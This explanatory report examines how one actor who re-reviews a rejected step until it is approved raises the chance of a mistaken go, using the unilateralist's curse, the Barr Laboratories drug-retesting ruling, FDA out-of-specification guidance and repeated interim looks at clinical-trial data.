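# How repeated risk reviews by one decision-maker reproduce the unilateralist's curse

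## The model: one actor, many reviews, and a "yes" that ends the process

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of groups of well-meaning actors to take harmful steps too often. It arises when any member can act alone and each relies on a private, imperfect estimate of the step's value. The most optimistic member then decides for everyone. One decision-maker can produce the same excess by assessing a step repeatedly, reconsidering after each refusal but stopping at the first approval. A drug manufacturer that keeps retesting a rejected batch may be in this position, as may an AI developer that keeps reconsidering a model it has withheld. Statisticians study a closely related problem called optional stopping, in which researchers use the results so far to decide when to stop collecting evidence.

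A review is one assessment of a risky step, ending in a decision of "go" or "no-go". A mistaken go is a decision to proceed with a step whose true value is negative.

### The curse among many actors

The name and the model come from Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their hypothetical cases, twenty nations can each cool the planet by emitting sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth judges that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead. One of their real cases is the release of rabbits in Australia. Many people could have released them in the mid-nineteenth century, and in 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin did, expecting that a few would do little harm. The rabbits' descendants ruined large areas of farmland.

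The model behind these cases is short. Let V* be the true value of the step, positive if it serves the common good and negative if it does not. Nobody observes V*. Each actor forms an estimate equal to V* plus an error d, and takes the step if the estimate comes out above zero. The errors are independent of one another and follow a distribution F, where F(x) is the chance that an error is no larger than x. If V* is negative, an actor goes wrong only when the error is large enough to lift the estimate past zero, that is, when d exceeds −V*. The chance of this is

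p = 1 − F(−V*).

With N actors, the step stays untaken only if all N of them avoid that error, which has probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one of them acts is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which V* is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1, so the harm is about as large as the usual error in judging it. A single actor mistakenly goes ahead 15.9% of the time. The chance that at least one actor does so is 29% with two actors and 49.9% with four, which Bostrom and colleagues round to "passing 50%".

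The actors in the model care only about the common good, and their estimates are unbiased, too high exactly as often as too low. They still take the step too often because the highest estimate decides the outcome. The average of many independent estimates lies close to the truth, but the highest tends to rise as the number of estimates grows. In the example, the highest of four estimates averages +0.03 and the highest of twelve averages +0.63, while the true value is −1. Auction theorists call the same effect the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overrates an item wins it and so tends to overpay.

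### The same formula with one actor

The same algebra can apply to one actor, with N as the number of reviews the actor carries out and P as the chance that at least one of them ends in a "go". The algebra describes what the actor does only if four conditions hold. First, the step can come up again after a "no". Second, after a "yes", the actor proceeds and holds no further review. Third, each review draws a new error, independent of earlier reviews. Fourth, the actor decides on the latest estimate alone. An actor who decides this way is a memoryless reviewer, while a pooling reviewer combines all the estimates so far before deciding.

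For a memoryless reviewer facing a step with V* = −1, the chance of a mistaken go is 15.9% at the first review, 49.9% by the fourth and 87% by the twelfth. The mistake takes an average of 1/p, or 6.3, reviews, which is about half a year for an actor who reviews once a month. It takes longer when the step is worse. At V* = −2, the chance of a mistaken go is 2.3% at a single review and 24% over twelve, and it does not pass 50% until the thirty-first.

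Someone who reads only the review that ends in "go" cannot tell how many refusals preceded it. At V* = −1, an estimate above zero averages about +0.5, whether it comes from the first review or the twelfth.

In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, a working-paper version of the argument, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) prove that P rises towards 1 as N grows, unless the step's harm exceeds the largest possible error, in which case no estimate is ever positive. They also point out that pessimism does not stop the rise, so long as large enough errors remain possible. Suppose a single reviewer's estimates average one unit too low. The risk from one review of the V* = −1 step drops from 15.9% to 2.3%, but the accumulated risk reaches 17% by the eighth review, slightly more than an unbiased reviewer's risk from a single review.

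This single-actor reading follows from the formula, though Bostrom and colleagues do not state it. They do remark that too many initiatives are likely to go ahead if such scenarios repeat, but they are referring to a series of different initiatives, each with its own group of potential actors, not to a single initiative that the same actor reconsiders.

A closer precedent is *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017), an essay on strategy for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The essay considers a social movement that repeatedly has the chance to make a decision it could not easily undo, such as allying itself with a political party. If the probability of making that decision never falls below some positive lower bound, however small, a movement that lasts long enough will almost certainly make it. This premise is weaker than fresh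 noise with a constant p, because the probability may vary between occasions, but the result is the same. The essay also discusses the unilateralist's curse, but as a separate problem among a group's members, and does not connect it to the recurring decision.

### What the extra reviews buy

Repeated reviews help when the actor underestimates a good step by chance. At V* = +1, the actor approves the step 84% of the time with one review and 99.9% of the time with up to four. An actor who worries mainly about missing good opportunities has some reason to repeat the review.

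Whether extra reviews are worthwhile depends on the mix of good and bad steps. Suppose that half the steps are worth +1 and half −1, and that reviewing takes no resources. One review per step yields an average of 0.34 per step. Allowing a second review after a refusal yields the same average, because it lets in as many bad steps as good ones. The average falls to 0.30 with up to three reviews, 0.25 with four and 0.06 with twelve. A third review raises the average only if more than 84% of the steps are good to begin with, and a fourth only if about 97% are, because most good steps pass early and those still waiting after several refusals are largely bad.

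These figures are based on the assumption that missing a good step is as bad as taking a harmful one. If the harm is much larger than the benefit, a memoryless reviewer does worse on average by adding even a second review.

### Which answer is final

The process produces too many mistaken approvals because a "yes" ends it, while a "no" can be reopened. Bostrom and colleagues describe the reverse problem, in which any one actor can block a step that needs everyone's cooperation, so the group acts too rarely. The single-actor counterpart is a rule that makes "no" final and "yes" provisional. Under such a rule, a step worth +1 that needed four approvals in a row would go ahead only half the time. An institution's choice of which answer can be reopened therefore determines which error becomes more common.

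Criminal law in the United States makes that choice openly, through the constitutional bar on trying a person twice for the same offence. In *Green v. United States* (1957), a jury had found Everett Green guilty of arson and second-degree murder but had returned no verdict on a charge of first-degree murder. Green appealed and won a new trial, at which the government again charged him with first-degree murder. The second jury convicted him, and the trial court imposed a mandatory death sentence, but the Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Justice Black wrote that repeated attempts to convict put a defendant through expense and ordeal and increase "the possibility that even though innocent he may be found guilty". The same reasoning underlies the formula, with a conviction in place of a "go". An acquittal is therefore final even when it appears to be wrong, whereas a convicted defendant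 may appeal. Some guilty people go free as an accepted consequence of this rule.

Outside the courtroom, a "yes" is often only partly final. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) describes a researcher whose computer screening finds a promising anti-malaria molecule but also flags possible side effects. Armstrong argues that the researcher should almost certainly pass it on, because drug development has many later stages for finding dangers, so a "yes" doesn't commit anyone to selling the drug. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most where society has not built such later checks, and names small chances of extreme harm, badly regulated fields and new technologies. Armstrong also argues that a large technology company that can release an innovation to a great many people at once should not rely on its own naive first judgement. A memoryless reviewer relies on its latest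 judgement, which is just as naive and no better informed than the first, and each repeated review adds another chance of error.

Bostrom and colleagues expect the problem to be milder when the actor can undo the step, but it doesn't disappear, because a mistake takes resources to undo and may do harm before anyone notices it.

### Fresh noise and shared error

The figures so far are based on independent errors. That is a strong assumption for N different actors and a much stronger one for a single actor, who brings the same training, the same methods and often the same data to each review. The error in a review can be written as the sum of two parts. Shared error, s, is the same in every review and comes from sources such as a blind spot or a flawed test. Fresh noise, e, changes each time. For any given s the reviews are independent, so the chance that all N end in "no" is G(−V* − s)^N,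 where G is the distribution function of e. Averaging this over s and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of mistakenly going ahead.

For V* = −1 and a total error variance of 1, numerical integration gives the following:

| Number of reviews | All error fresh | Half the variance shared | Four-fifths shared | All error shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 4 | 50% | 37% | 28% | 16% |
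| 12 | 87% | 57% | 38% | 16% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 84% | 55% | 16% |

If all the error is shared, every review gives the same result as the first. The actor either proceeds after the first review or never does, so repeating the review doesn't increase the risk. It doesn't reduce the risk either, because later reviews would miss any fault the first one missed.

When reviews share some of their error but not all of it, an actor who has already refused four times probably has a shared error that leans towards refusal, so a fifth refusal is likelier than the first was. With half the variance shared, the chance of a "go" is 15.9% at the first review and averages just under 5% per review from the fifth to the twelfth. The accumulated risk still keeps rising, and a hundred half-shared reviews carry about as much of it as eleven reviews with wholly fresh errors.

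Guessing competitions at a Dutch casino chain provide some evidence of where real judges fall between these columns. Visitors estimated how many small objects a transparent container held, and many entered more than once. In *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) analysed about 1.2 million estimates and found that each person's lasting bias had about twice the variance of the random noise. The correlation between two guesses by the same person was above 0.8 when they were entered at one sitting and about 0.5 when they were entered several weeks apart. Under the model above, that correlation is the shared fraction of the variance, so the two situations correspond roughly to the four-fifths and one-half columns of the table. The two guesses landed on opposite sides of the true number about 15% of the time at one sitting and over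 25% of the time after several weeks.

These numbers have three limitations. Players chose their own timing, so the gap may not explain the whole difference. The correlations leave out any error common to all players, which also counts as shared error here. Guessing how many imitation pearls are in a jar is quite different from assessing a dangerous technology.

Expertise seems to shrink fresh noise more than lasting error. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise*, showed people between 50 and 100 asterisks for two seconds and asked how many there were, ten times for each quantity. Averaging each untrained participant's own answers improved accuracy. A second group first did twelve practice trials with feedback. Measured as squared proportional error, their fresh noise was a tenth of the untrained group's (0.005 against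 0.05), while their lasting error was about a quarter as large (0.021 against 0.09). Averaging their own answers did not help. If this carries over to professional reviewers, they will reverse themselves by accident less often than novices, but a string of identical verdicts from one reviewer will be weak evidence that the verdict is right.

Professionals still sometimes change their decisions when they review the same evidence again. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) gave 72 examiners pairs of prints that each had already compared about seven months earlier. The prints were the same both times, so any change came from the examiner. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their match decisions and 90.1% of their non-match decisions. Most of the changed decisions became "inconclusive" rather than the opposite verdict,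 so full reversals happened fewer than one in ten times.

### How one actor differs from many

Correlated errors make a single actor safer than N independent ones for the same number of estimates. Memory could make it safer still. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, shows how much the original result depends on actors following only their own impressions. An actor's choice matters only if nobody else has acted, in which case the others have presumably judged the step to be bad. A rational actor weighs that before trusting a favourable impression, and if everyone else simply follows their own impression, the best response is to hold back. Among strangers, this requires a fairly sophisticated inference about people who may never meet. A single actor only has to consult its own files, since a fifth review takes place because the first four ended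 in "no". Such an actor is memoryless only if its procedures make it so, for example if a new team does not see the old assessments or if only the most recent report counts.

How people behave in practice is less clear. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors and AI researchers. Participants shared a goal but held different information, and any of them could impose a risky event on the rest. They generally acted too often, going ahead when the expected benefit, based on their own information, was only slight. Reluctance to bear sole responsibility for a bad outcome reduced this excess when few people could act and they knew that the stakes were high. A lone reviewer always bears sole responsibility, which may add some restraint. But participants in these experiments had to consider what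 other people might know, and someone who discounts a stranger's unseen doubts may treat their own recorded refusal differently.

Other differences make the single actor more dangerous. Technology and wealth fix the number of nations able to cool the planet at any given moment, but the number of reviews has no fixed limit. An actor who decides in advance to hold at most four reviews of the V* = −1 step faces the 49.9% risk. If the actor instead keeps reviewing until the answer is "yes", and each review has fresh normal noise, it is certain to go ahead by mistake eventually, however bad the step is.

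The actor also chooses when to review. It can reopen the question after an encouraging result or under pressure from a competitor, when its estimates are likely to be too optimistic. The schedule matters even when the actor isn't trying to get a yes. Leaving several weeks between reviews, rather than holding them back to back, makes the estimates less correlated, so they carry more information together. This helps a reviewer who pools them but raises the risk for a memoryless one. If the casino correlations applied, a memoryless reviewer would reach a mistaken go 38% of the time with twelve reviews close together and 57% of the time with twelve spread over many months.

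Finally, the step under review may change between reviews, whereas many actors who judge it at the same moment all judge the same thing. A developer who returns to a rejected product after six months may have repaired the fault, in which case V* has changed and the earlier "no" applied to a different version. A new review is then proper, and a "yes" may be correct. Partial repairs are harder to handle. If the changes raise V* from −1 to −0.5, the chance that a single review ends in "go" rises from 16% to 31%, even though the step is still harmful.

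## Barr Laboratories: retesting a failed drug batch until it passes

Retesting a batch of tablets doesn't change the batch, so if one test fails and the next passes, the difference comes from the testing or from which tablets the laboratory picked. A manufacturer can exploit this by retesting a failed batch until it passes, then releasing it on that result and disregarding the failures. The US medicines regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), calls this "testing into compliance". In this report's terms, each test is a review, releasing the batch is a "go", and a manufacturer that disregards earlier failures is a memoryless reviewer.

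Judge Alfred Wolin of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey issued the best-known ruling on the practice, *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc*, on 4 February 1993. Barr made sixty drug products at plants in New York and New Jersey. In 1989 FDA inspectors criticised the company for not investigating failed tests and not explaining its retests, and they recorded many of the same faults in 1991 and 1992. In June 1992 the government asked the court to order Barr to suspend, recall or change many of its products. Barr had already sued the government over rules it considered ad hoc.

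### What Barr did after a failing result

Laboratories judge a whole batch from a small sample. An assay measures how much active ingredient the product contains. In most of the examples in the case, the result had to fall between 90 and 110 percent of the intended amount. A content uniformity test measures how much the dose varies from tablet to tablet, and a dissolution test measures how the ingredient dissolves. A value outside the limits is called an out-of-specification result. A laboratory mistake, such as a wrong calculation, can produce one even when the batch is sound. The batch is defective if the cause was an operator's or machine's error during manufacture, or a flaw in the manufacturing process itself.

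For years Barr rejected failing results because a later test had passed. In microbiological testing it threw the first result away without evaluating it. By the time of the hearings it had adopted a more careful procedure for chemical tests. The laboratory first looked for a mistake. If it found none, two other analysts retested the same sample. If both retests passed, Barr averaged all three results and released the batch if the average was within the limits. If the average fell outside them, Barr took a new sample from the batch (resampling), which gave the batch another chance to pass.

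### What Judge Wolin decided

The government argued that a single failing result means the batch fails, unless the manufacturer can show that the result is invalid. Its expert applied this rule even to one bad tablet in a million. Barr replied that a batch has not failed until further tests confirm the first result. Judge Wolin called the government's position "extreme" and accepted that a failing result raises doubt about a batch but doesn't prove that it is bad. However, he rejected most of Barr's methods for resolving that doubt.

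The ruling requires an investigation before any retest. The analyst and a supervisor must check the notebook, the calculations and the instrument, and keep a written record. Retesting is proper if they find a laboratory mistake or can't find a cause, but not if they trace the failure to manufacturing, because then the first result was correct and more tests won't improve the tablets.

Judge Wolin left the number of retests to scientific judgement but required a manufacturer's written procedure to set a point at which testing stops. If the results are unsatisfactory at that point, the manufacturer must reject the batch. The manufacturer also can't release a batch when only half or two-thirds of its finished-product tests have passed. For example, results of 89, 91 and 91 against a lower limit of 90 call for more testing.

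The ruling restricts resampling more tightly than retesting. A manufacturer may resample only where the official drug standards provide for it, or where it has evidence, not just a suspicion, that the first sample did not represent the batch. The stricter rule makes sense because retesting the same sample introduces only new laboratory error, while testing a new sample introduces new sampling error as well. This adds to the risk of passing a bad batch if the manufacturer keeps only the latest result.

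Barr's own statistician, Sanford Bolton, testified that two acceptable retests of a sample could not justify discarding its failing result. Judge Wolin granted a preliminary injunction that stopped Barr from distributing 24 products until it showed that their manufacturing processes were reliable. The government had asked for fifteen batches to be recalled, and he ordered Barr to recall twelve, eight of them because Barr had released them on the basis of a passing resample.

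He also accepted some retested batches. One batch of hydroxyzine capsules had failed both its assay and its uniformity tests, but he let it stay on the market because Barr had investigated each problem thoroughly, found that the analysts in the uniformity tests had not followed the protocol, and based its decision on all the data.

### How many passes outweigh a failure

Suppose that a bad batch passes any one test 20% of the time and that the tests' errors are independent. By the formula for repeated reviews, eight tests give an 83% chance of at least one pass. Kuwahara (2007), in *A History of the OOS Problem*, mentions known cases in which managers ordered seven or eight retests in the hope of a pass.

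Someone who keeps all the results can weigh them with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results if the batch is good divided by their probability if it is bad. A ratio above 1 is evidence that the batch is good, and one below 1 that it is bad. For independent results, the overall ratio is the product of the individual ratios.

Suppose a good batch passes 95% of the time, which roughly follows from the usual practice, as Kuwahara describes it, of setting the limits two standard deviations either side of the average. If a bad batch passes 20% of the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, and a failure has a ratio of 0.05/0.80, or one-sixteenth. A failure followed by a pass gives 4.75/16, or about 0.3, so the two results together are evidence against the batch. If the manufacturer discards the failure, the ratio appears to be 4.75 in the batch's favour.

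The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a batch whose true value is only just outside the limit. Ordinary measurement error will make such a batch pass a test about half the time.

| Results | Bad batch passes 20% of tests | Bad batch passes 50% of tests |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, failure discarded | 4.75 | 1.9 |
| One pass, one failure | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Two passes, one failure | 1.4 | 0.36 |
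| Three passes, one failure | 6.7 | 0.69 |
| Five passes, one failure | 150 | 2.5 |
| Seven passes, one failure | 3,400 | 8.9 |

The odds that a batch is good after testing are the odds before testing multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If nine in ten batches of a product are good, a batch that fails one test and passes another has a 73% chance of being good, but a manufacturer that has discarded the failure will believe the chance is 98%. If only half the batches are good, the two figures are 23% and 83%. Judge Wolin made the same point when he required manufacturers to interpret retests in light of the product's history.

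Discarding failures also misleads anyone who sees only the final certificate. Suppose a buyer knows that the manufacturer would test up to eight times and report only a pass. A good batch is almost certain to yield such a report, but a bad one yields it 83% of the time. The certificate is therefore only about 1.2 times (1/0.83) as likely to come from a good batch as from a bad one, which makes it nearly worthless as evidence. If the full record was seven failures and then a pass, a good batch is about 57 million times less likely than a bad one to have produced it.

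The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey wrote in a footnote that passing results in three of four tests, or in five of six, cannot overcome a failure, "but possibly 7 of 8" can. The court relied on the testimony of David Mulligan, an FDA inspector, and cited no calculation. Kuwahara reports that a number of companies nonetheless adopted a "seven replicate rule", and objects that neither the rule nor the testimony had any scientific foundation.

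That criticism of the rule is fair, but it is a little hard on the footnote. If the concern is a batch that passes only 20% of its tests, five passes and one failure are already strong evidence that this batch is better than that, and the inspector's threshold looks too strict. The threshold looks about right for ruling out a borderline batch, since three passes in four still count against the batch and the evidence becomes fairly strong only at seven in eight. The right number depends on how variable the test is and which kind of bad batch the manufacturer is worried about. Judge Wolin wrote "possibly" in the footnote and rejected any inflexible retesting rule elsewhere in the opinion, so the companies that settled on seven read more into the footnote than he wrote.

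Even fifty passes can be too few to outweigh one failure. In a uniformity test of ten tablets from one of the recalled batches, aspirin with codeine, one tablet had a codeine value of 64.8. Any value below 75 should have stopped the release. Barr tested fifty more tablets, all of which passed, and released the batch. But as Judge Wolin noted, a failure and a run of passes don't contradict each other in this kind of test. Most tablets in a badly mixed batch are acceptable. If one tablet in fifty is badly off in such a batch, and one in 100,000 in a well-mixed batch, the fifty passes favour the well-mixed batch by only 2.7 to 1, while the single bad tablet counts against it by 2,000 to 1.

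The large ratios in the table also depend on the errors being independent. If the sample is unrepresentative or the instrument is miscalibrated, seven retests would repeat the same error.

### Requiring two passes in a row

A cautious manufacturer might refuse to act on a single pass and wait for two in succession. This delays the mistake without preventing it. If each review has a probability p of ending in "go", the average wait for two in a row is

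(1 + p)/p².

The formula follows from treating each "no" as a fresh start. An immediate "no" uses up one review, and a "yes" followed by a "no" uses up two. For the step considered earlier, with a 15.9% chance of a mistaken "yes" at each review, requiring two in a row raises the average wait from 6.3 reviews to 46. The risk over twelve reviews falls from 87% to 22%, but it passes 50% at the 32nd review and keeps rising. Requiring three in a row raises the average wait to about 296.

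The extra protection might satisfy an institution that reviews something once a year, but a laboratory that can run several tests a day would get through 46 of them quickly. The rule also still ignores earlier failures, so a batch that failed thirty times and then passed twice would qualify.

Fixing the number of tests and counting every result works much better. If the manufacturer runs exactly eight tests and requires at least seven passes, a good batch succeeds 94% of the time. A bad batch that passes 20% of its tests succeeds about once in 12,000 attempts.

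### The FDA's rules on retesting

The FDA passed the ruling on to its inspectors that July in its *Guide to Inspections of Pharmaceutical Quality Control Laboratories* (1993). It told them that a manufacturer with an unexplained failure cannot run two retests and release the batch based on the average of the three results. It also cautioned that the court's opinion was an excellent guide but not binding precedent.

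The FDA's current guidance, *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), is non-binding but based on binding regulations. Under this guidance, a manufacturer should set the maximum number of retests in advance, in a written procedure, and should not change that number according to the results. If the results are still unsatisfactory at the limit, the manufacturer must reject the batch or hold it for further investigation. It may invalidate a failing result only if it has observed and documented an event in the test that could reasonably have caused the failure. Otherwise, it should report every result, passing or failing, and consider all of them before deciding whether to release the batch.

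These rules depend on one another. A limit of seven retests would still let a bad batch through 83% of the time if a single pass were enough for release. Counting every result prevents this. If a batch that fails its first test must then pass all seven retests, a bad batch is released 20.001% of the time, almost exactly its chance of passing a single test, and a good batch is released 98.5% of the time.

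Barr's later procedure falls between these two. Leaving aside the averaging, requiring both retests to pass would release 23% of bad batches, only slightly more than a single test would. For a borderline batch, the same rule raises the chance of release from 50% to 62.5%. Testing a second sample in the same way would raise the share of bad batches released to 41%, which supports Judge Wolin's decision to be especially strict about resampling.

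The rule on invalidating results addresses a subtler way to discard failures. A laboratory that looks for mistakes only after a failure will find them only in failing tests and miss those that turned a failure into a pass. The FDA's requirement of a documented cause limits this bias but doesn't remove it. The agency also says that an analyst who knows a test has gone wrong, for example because some solution spilled, should record this and stop rather than finish the test to see the result. It adds that a low result just within the limits should also cause concern.

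Once the manufacturer has rejected the batch, the FDA sets no limit on further testing to find the cause. Repeated testing is then harmless because no result can release the batch.

The guidance still allows a manufacturer to release a batch after an unexplained failure. In the FDA's example, the limits are 90.0 to 110.0 percent, the first assay gives 89.5, and seven retests give values between 98.8 and 99.1. The manufacturer finds no laboratory mistake and nothing unusual in production, and the product's history and other tests are reassuring. After a thorough investigation, its quality unit might conclude that the 89.5 did not reflect the batch. The spacing of the values matters more here than the count of passes and failures. The seven retests have a standard deviation of about 0.1, and the first result is nearly ninety standard deviations below their mean. Ordinary variation in the retests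 could hardly produce such a gap, which suggests an unidentified error in the first test. The FDA therefore expects the manufacturer to follow up if it concludes that the manufacturing process did not cause the failure.

### Whether the rules misread statistics

Kuwahara, a consultant to drug manufacturers, condemns testing into compliance as firmly as the FDA does, and considers a passing retest one more draw from the same population of results, no more valid than the failure before it. But Kuwahara disagrees with the FDA about the remedy. If 5% of results on good batches fall outside the limits by chance, many failures have no cause for an investigation to find. Yet the rules require manufacturers to investigate before they retest, even though a retest could show whether chance was responsible. Kuwahara would retest first and calculate the number of retests from the known variability of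 the product and the test.

Kuwahara also predicted that requiring laboratories to explain random failures would give them a motive to blame laboratory error, so that they could discard the results and test again. *FDA Warning Letter Criticises Handling of OOS Results at a Contract Laboratory* summarises a later case that fits this prediction. In a letter dated 12 November 2025, the FDA objected that a testing laboratory had repeatedly given "unknown laboratory error" as the cause of microbiological failures and had relied on retesting. Under the FDA's existing guidance, an unknown error is not a documented cause, so the failing result has to stay in the record.

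Averaging is the other point of dispute. The FDA objects to averaging a failing result with its retests because the average hides how much the results vary. It gives two examples, again with a lower limit of 90: results of 89, 90 and 91, and results of 80, 85 and 105. Both sets average 90 and would meet the limit. But the retests in the first set tend to confirm that the batch is low, and the results in the second are so scattered that the test itself may be unreliable.

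Kuwahara replies that an average is meant to estimate the central value, while the standard deviation measures the variation. This reply works for the FDA's example, where the standard deviations are 1 and about 13, so anyone who saw them beside the averages could tell the two sets apart. Averaging is also a form of pooling, and a manufacturer that averages a failing result with its retests handles that result better than one that discards it.

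But the average alone isn't enough to justify releasing a batch. If the limit is 90 and the results are 89, 90 and 91, the best estimate of the true value is 90, and the true value is about as likely to be below the limit as above it. The FDA's instruction to examine the individual results guards against releasing a batch on those odds, and so would requiring the average to exceed the limit by a margin suited to the test's variability. Kuwahara's criticism is stronger against the ban on using outlier tests, which identify statistically extreme values, to set aside chemical results. Judge Wolin inferred that ban mainly because the official drug standards didn't mention such use. He added that chemical assays are much more precise than microbiological ones, but an outlier test compares a value with the spread of the other results, so it can be applied to precise assays too.

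### Recent enforcement

Thirty-three years after the ruling, the FDA is still finding companies that retest failed products until they pass. In a warning letter of 22 April, *Active Cosmetics Manufacturing Inc* (2026), the agency told a maker of skin products that it had failed to investigate microbiological failures adequately and had released batches on the basis of passing retests. *FDA warns drugmakers over contamination controls, inadequate investigations* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes a July letter to Spa De Soleil, a Californian maker of non-prescription skin products. The company had not properly investigated 51 failing or out-of-limit results between May 2024 and July 2025, and had resampled and retested products to try to get passes. The letters cover inspections of particular plants, so they don't show how common the practice is across the industry.

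The most detailed recent case is the FDA's *ABS Corporation MARCS-CMS 732115* (2026), a letter of 23 July to a Nebraska manufacturer of animal drugs. One finished batch gave a result of 4.03, which was outside its limits. The FDA redacted the property measured and the limits. The company retested three bottles and got 4.49, 4.51 and 4.40, the last of which also failed. It averaged the three retests, which gives 4.47, and released the batch on 21 July 2025. Including the original 4.03 would have lowered the average to 4.36, below the 4.40 that had failed by itself.

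The company did not need statistics to decide about this batch, because its own investigation had found why it failed. A measurement during production had been out of range, and staff had not made the adjustment that the production instructions required. The first failure was therefore genuine, and under Judge Wolin's ruling no number of retests could have overturned it.

With another product, the company raised the limit instead of repeating the test. After seventeen samples of a tablet tested too strong, someone crossed out the upper limit in the batch record and wrote in a higher one without giving a reason. One result exceeded even the new limit, but the company did not investigate it and sold the batch in March 2024.

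## Clinical trials: looking repeatedly at accumulating data

Investigators in a clinical trial normally keep every patient's result, whereas a drug laboratory that retests a batch can throw away the failing result. The investigators are pooling reviewers, because at each look they analyse all the data collected so far. Repeated looks still raise their chance of error if they stop the trial at the first favourable result, but much more slowly than for a memoryless reviewer. Statisticians calculated this increase in the 1960s and have since developed several ways to prevent it.

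### Significance tests and early looks

In a simple trial, investigators randomly assign patients to a new treatment or to a comparison, such as a placebo. Even if the treatments work equally well, the two groups' results will differ somewhat by chance. To judge whether the difference is larger than chance would usually produce, investigators divide it by its standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference. If the treatments are equally good, the resulting number, z, falls outside the range from −1.96 to +1.96 only 5% of the time. Investigators who declare an effect whenever z is outside that range therefore have a false-positive rate of 5%.

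*Error control*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, works through an example with 200 studies. Half of them test something that has no effect, and each has a 5% chance of a false positive. The other half test a real effect, which each study has an 80% chance of detecting. On average, the studies produce 80 true positives and 5 false ones. The 5% covers errors in both directions, so a useless new treatment will wrongly appear better than the comparison in half of the false positives and worse in the other half.

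Investigators look at the data before a trial's planned end mainly to protect patients. If one treatment is clearly better after half the patients have enrolled, continuing means giving some of the remaining patients the worse one. *Interim Analysis* (DeMets and Lan, 1994) traces the case for early looks to the principle in the Greenberg Report, finished in 1967, that a trial should run no longer than it needs to establish a benefit. The report also led to independent monitoring committees, which see the interim results and advise on whether to stop.

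### How the false-positive rate rises

In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe published the standard calculation of the false-positive rate for an investigator who tests the data after every new observation, stops as soon as the result is significant at the 5% level, and otherwise continues up to some maximum. For normally distributed data, they tracked the distribution of the running total of the observations. At each look, they removed the part beyond the significance limits, because trials in that part would have stopped, and added the random variation of the next observation to the rest. The removed parts add up to the false-positive rate.

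In *Statistics*, a two-page note in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, McPherson (1974) told doctors that ten looks at the data raise a nominal 5% false-positive rate to nearly 20%. The table below compares the false-positive rates for repeated looks at accumulating data with those for the same number of independent tests. The values for two and five looks come from Skovlund (2021), *Analyser underveis i randomiserte studier*, and those for ten or more from Ludbrook (2003), *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*. Both took them from the 1969 calculations. The last column gives the rate for N independent tests, 1 − 0.95^N.

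| Number of looks | False-positive rate, growing data | False-positive rate, independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 50 | 32% | 92% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |

Ten looks at growing data are about half as likely to produce a false positive as ten independent tests, because the looks share most of their data. If the looks are evenly spaced, the tenth uses all the patients from the ninth and adds only a ninth more. The correlation between z at look j and z at a later look k is √(j/k), which is 0.95 for the ninth and tenth looks and 0.32 for the first and tenth. A trial that was not significant at the ninth look is therefore unlikely to become so at the tenth. Early looks add more to the risk of a false positive, since the second look doubles the data and can easily change the result.

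The false-positive rate rises less when each observation is a simple yes or no. Five identical results in a row would occur by chance 6.25% of the time, so no test can reach the 5% significance level before the sixth observation. Ludbrook gives a false-positive rate of 5.5% by the tenth observation and 22.7% by the hundredth when the data are tested after every observation. The Statistics in Seattle blog post *Weekend at Bernoulli's* checked the exact calculations by simulating 10,000 trials for each maximum size, and also found 22.7% at a hundred observations, and 26% at 150.

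### Looking without a limit

Ludbrook, a surgeon writing about laboratory research, describes experimenters who never planned a sample size. When their results fall just short of significance, they do a few more experiments and test again, and they continue until they reach the 5% level or give up. An experimenter who never gave up would be certain to reach it eventually, even if the effect being tested did not exist.

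Suppose each look uses a hundred times as much data as the one before. The old data make up only a hundredth of the total, so each look is nearly a fresh test with a 5% chance of a false positive. As the number of looks grows, the chance of at least one false positive approaches 100%, by the same formula as for independent reviews.

A theorem called the law of the iterated logarithm gives the exact result. Let S be the sum of n independent random errors, each with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The test statistic z is S/√n. As n grows, the highest peaks of z keep returning to a level of about

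√(2 ln ln n),

which has no upper limit, so z will at some point pass any fixed threshold. But the level rises extremely slowly. It reaches 1.96 at about 920 observations and 3 at about 10^39, so the certainty belongs to a very distant future. A hundred looks carry a 37% risk.

The theorem applies when the true effect is exactly zero. If the treatment is harmful, the total harm grows in proportion to n, while the total random error grows only about as fast as √n. The harm eventually outweighs any lucky run, so a false finding of benefit will probably come early or not at all.

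The same reasoning applies to the steps considered earlier in this report. Suppose a pooling reviewer averages all the estimates so far, each with an independent error of standard deviation 1, and approves the step as soon as the average is above zero. If the step's true value is −1, the chance of mistaken approval rises from 15.9% at the first review to only 20% over an unlimited number of reviews, while for a memoryless reviewer it rises to 100%. Pooling gives much less protection when the harm is small compared with the noise. At a true value of −0.1, the pooling reviewer has an 87% chance of ever approving the step.

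### Stricter thresholds

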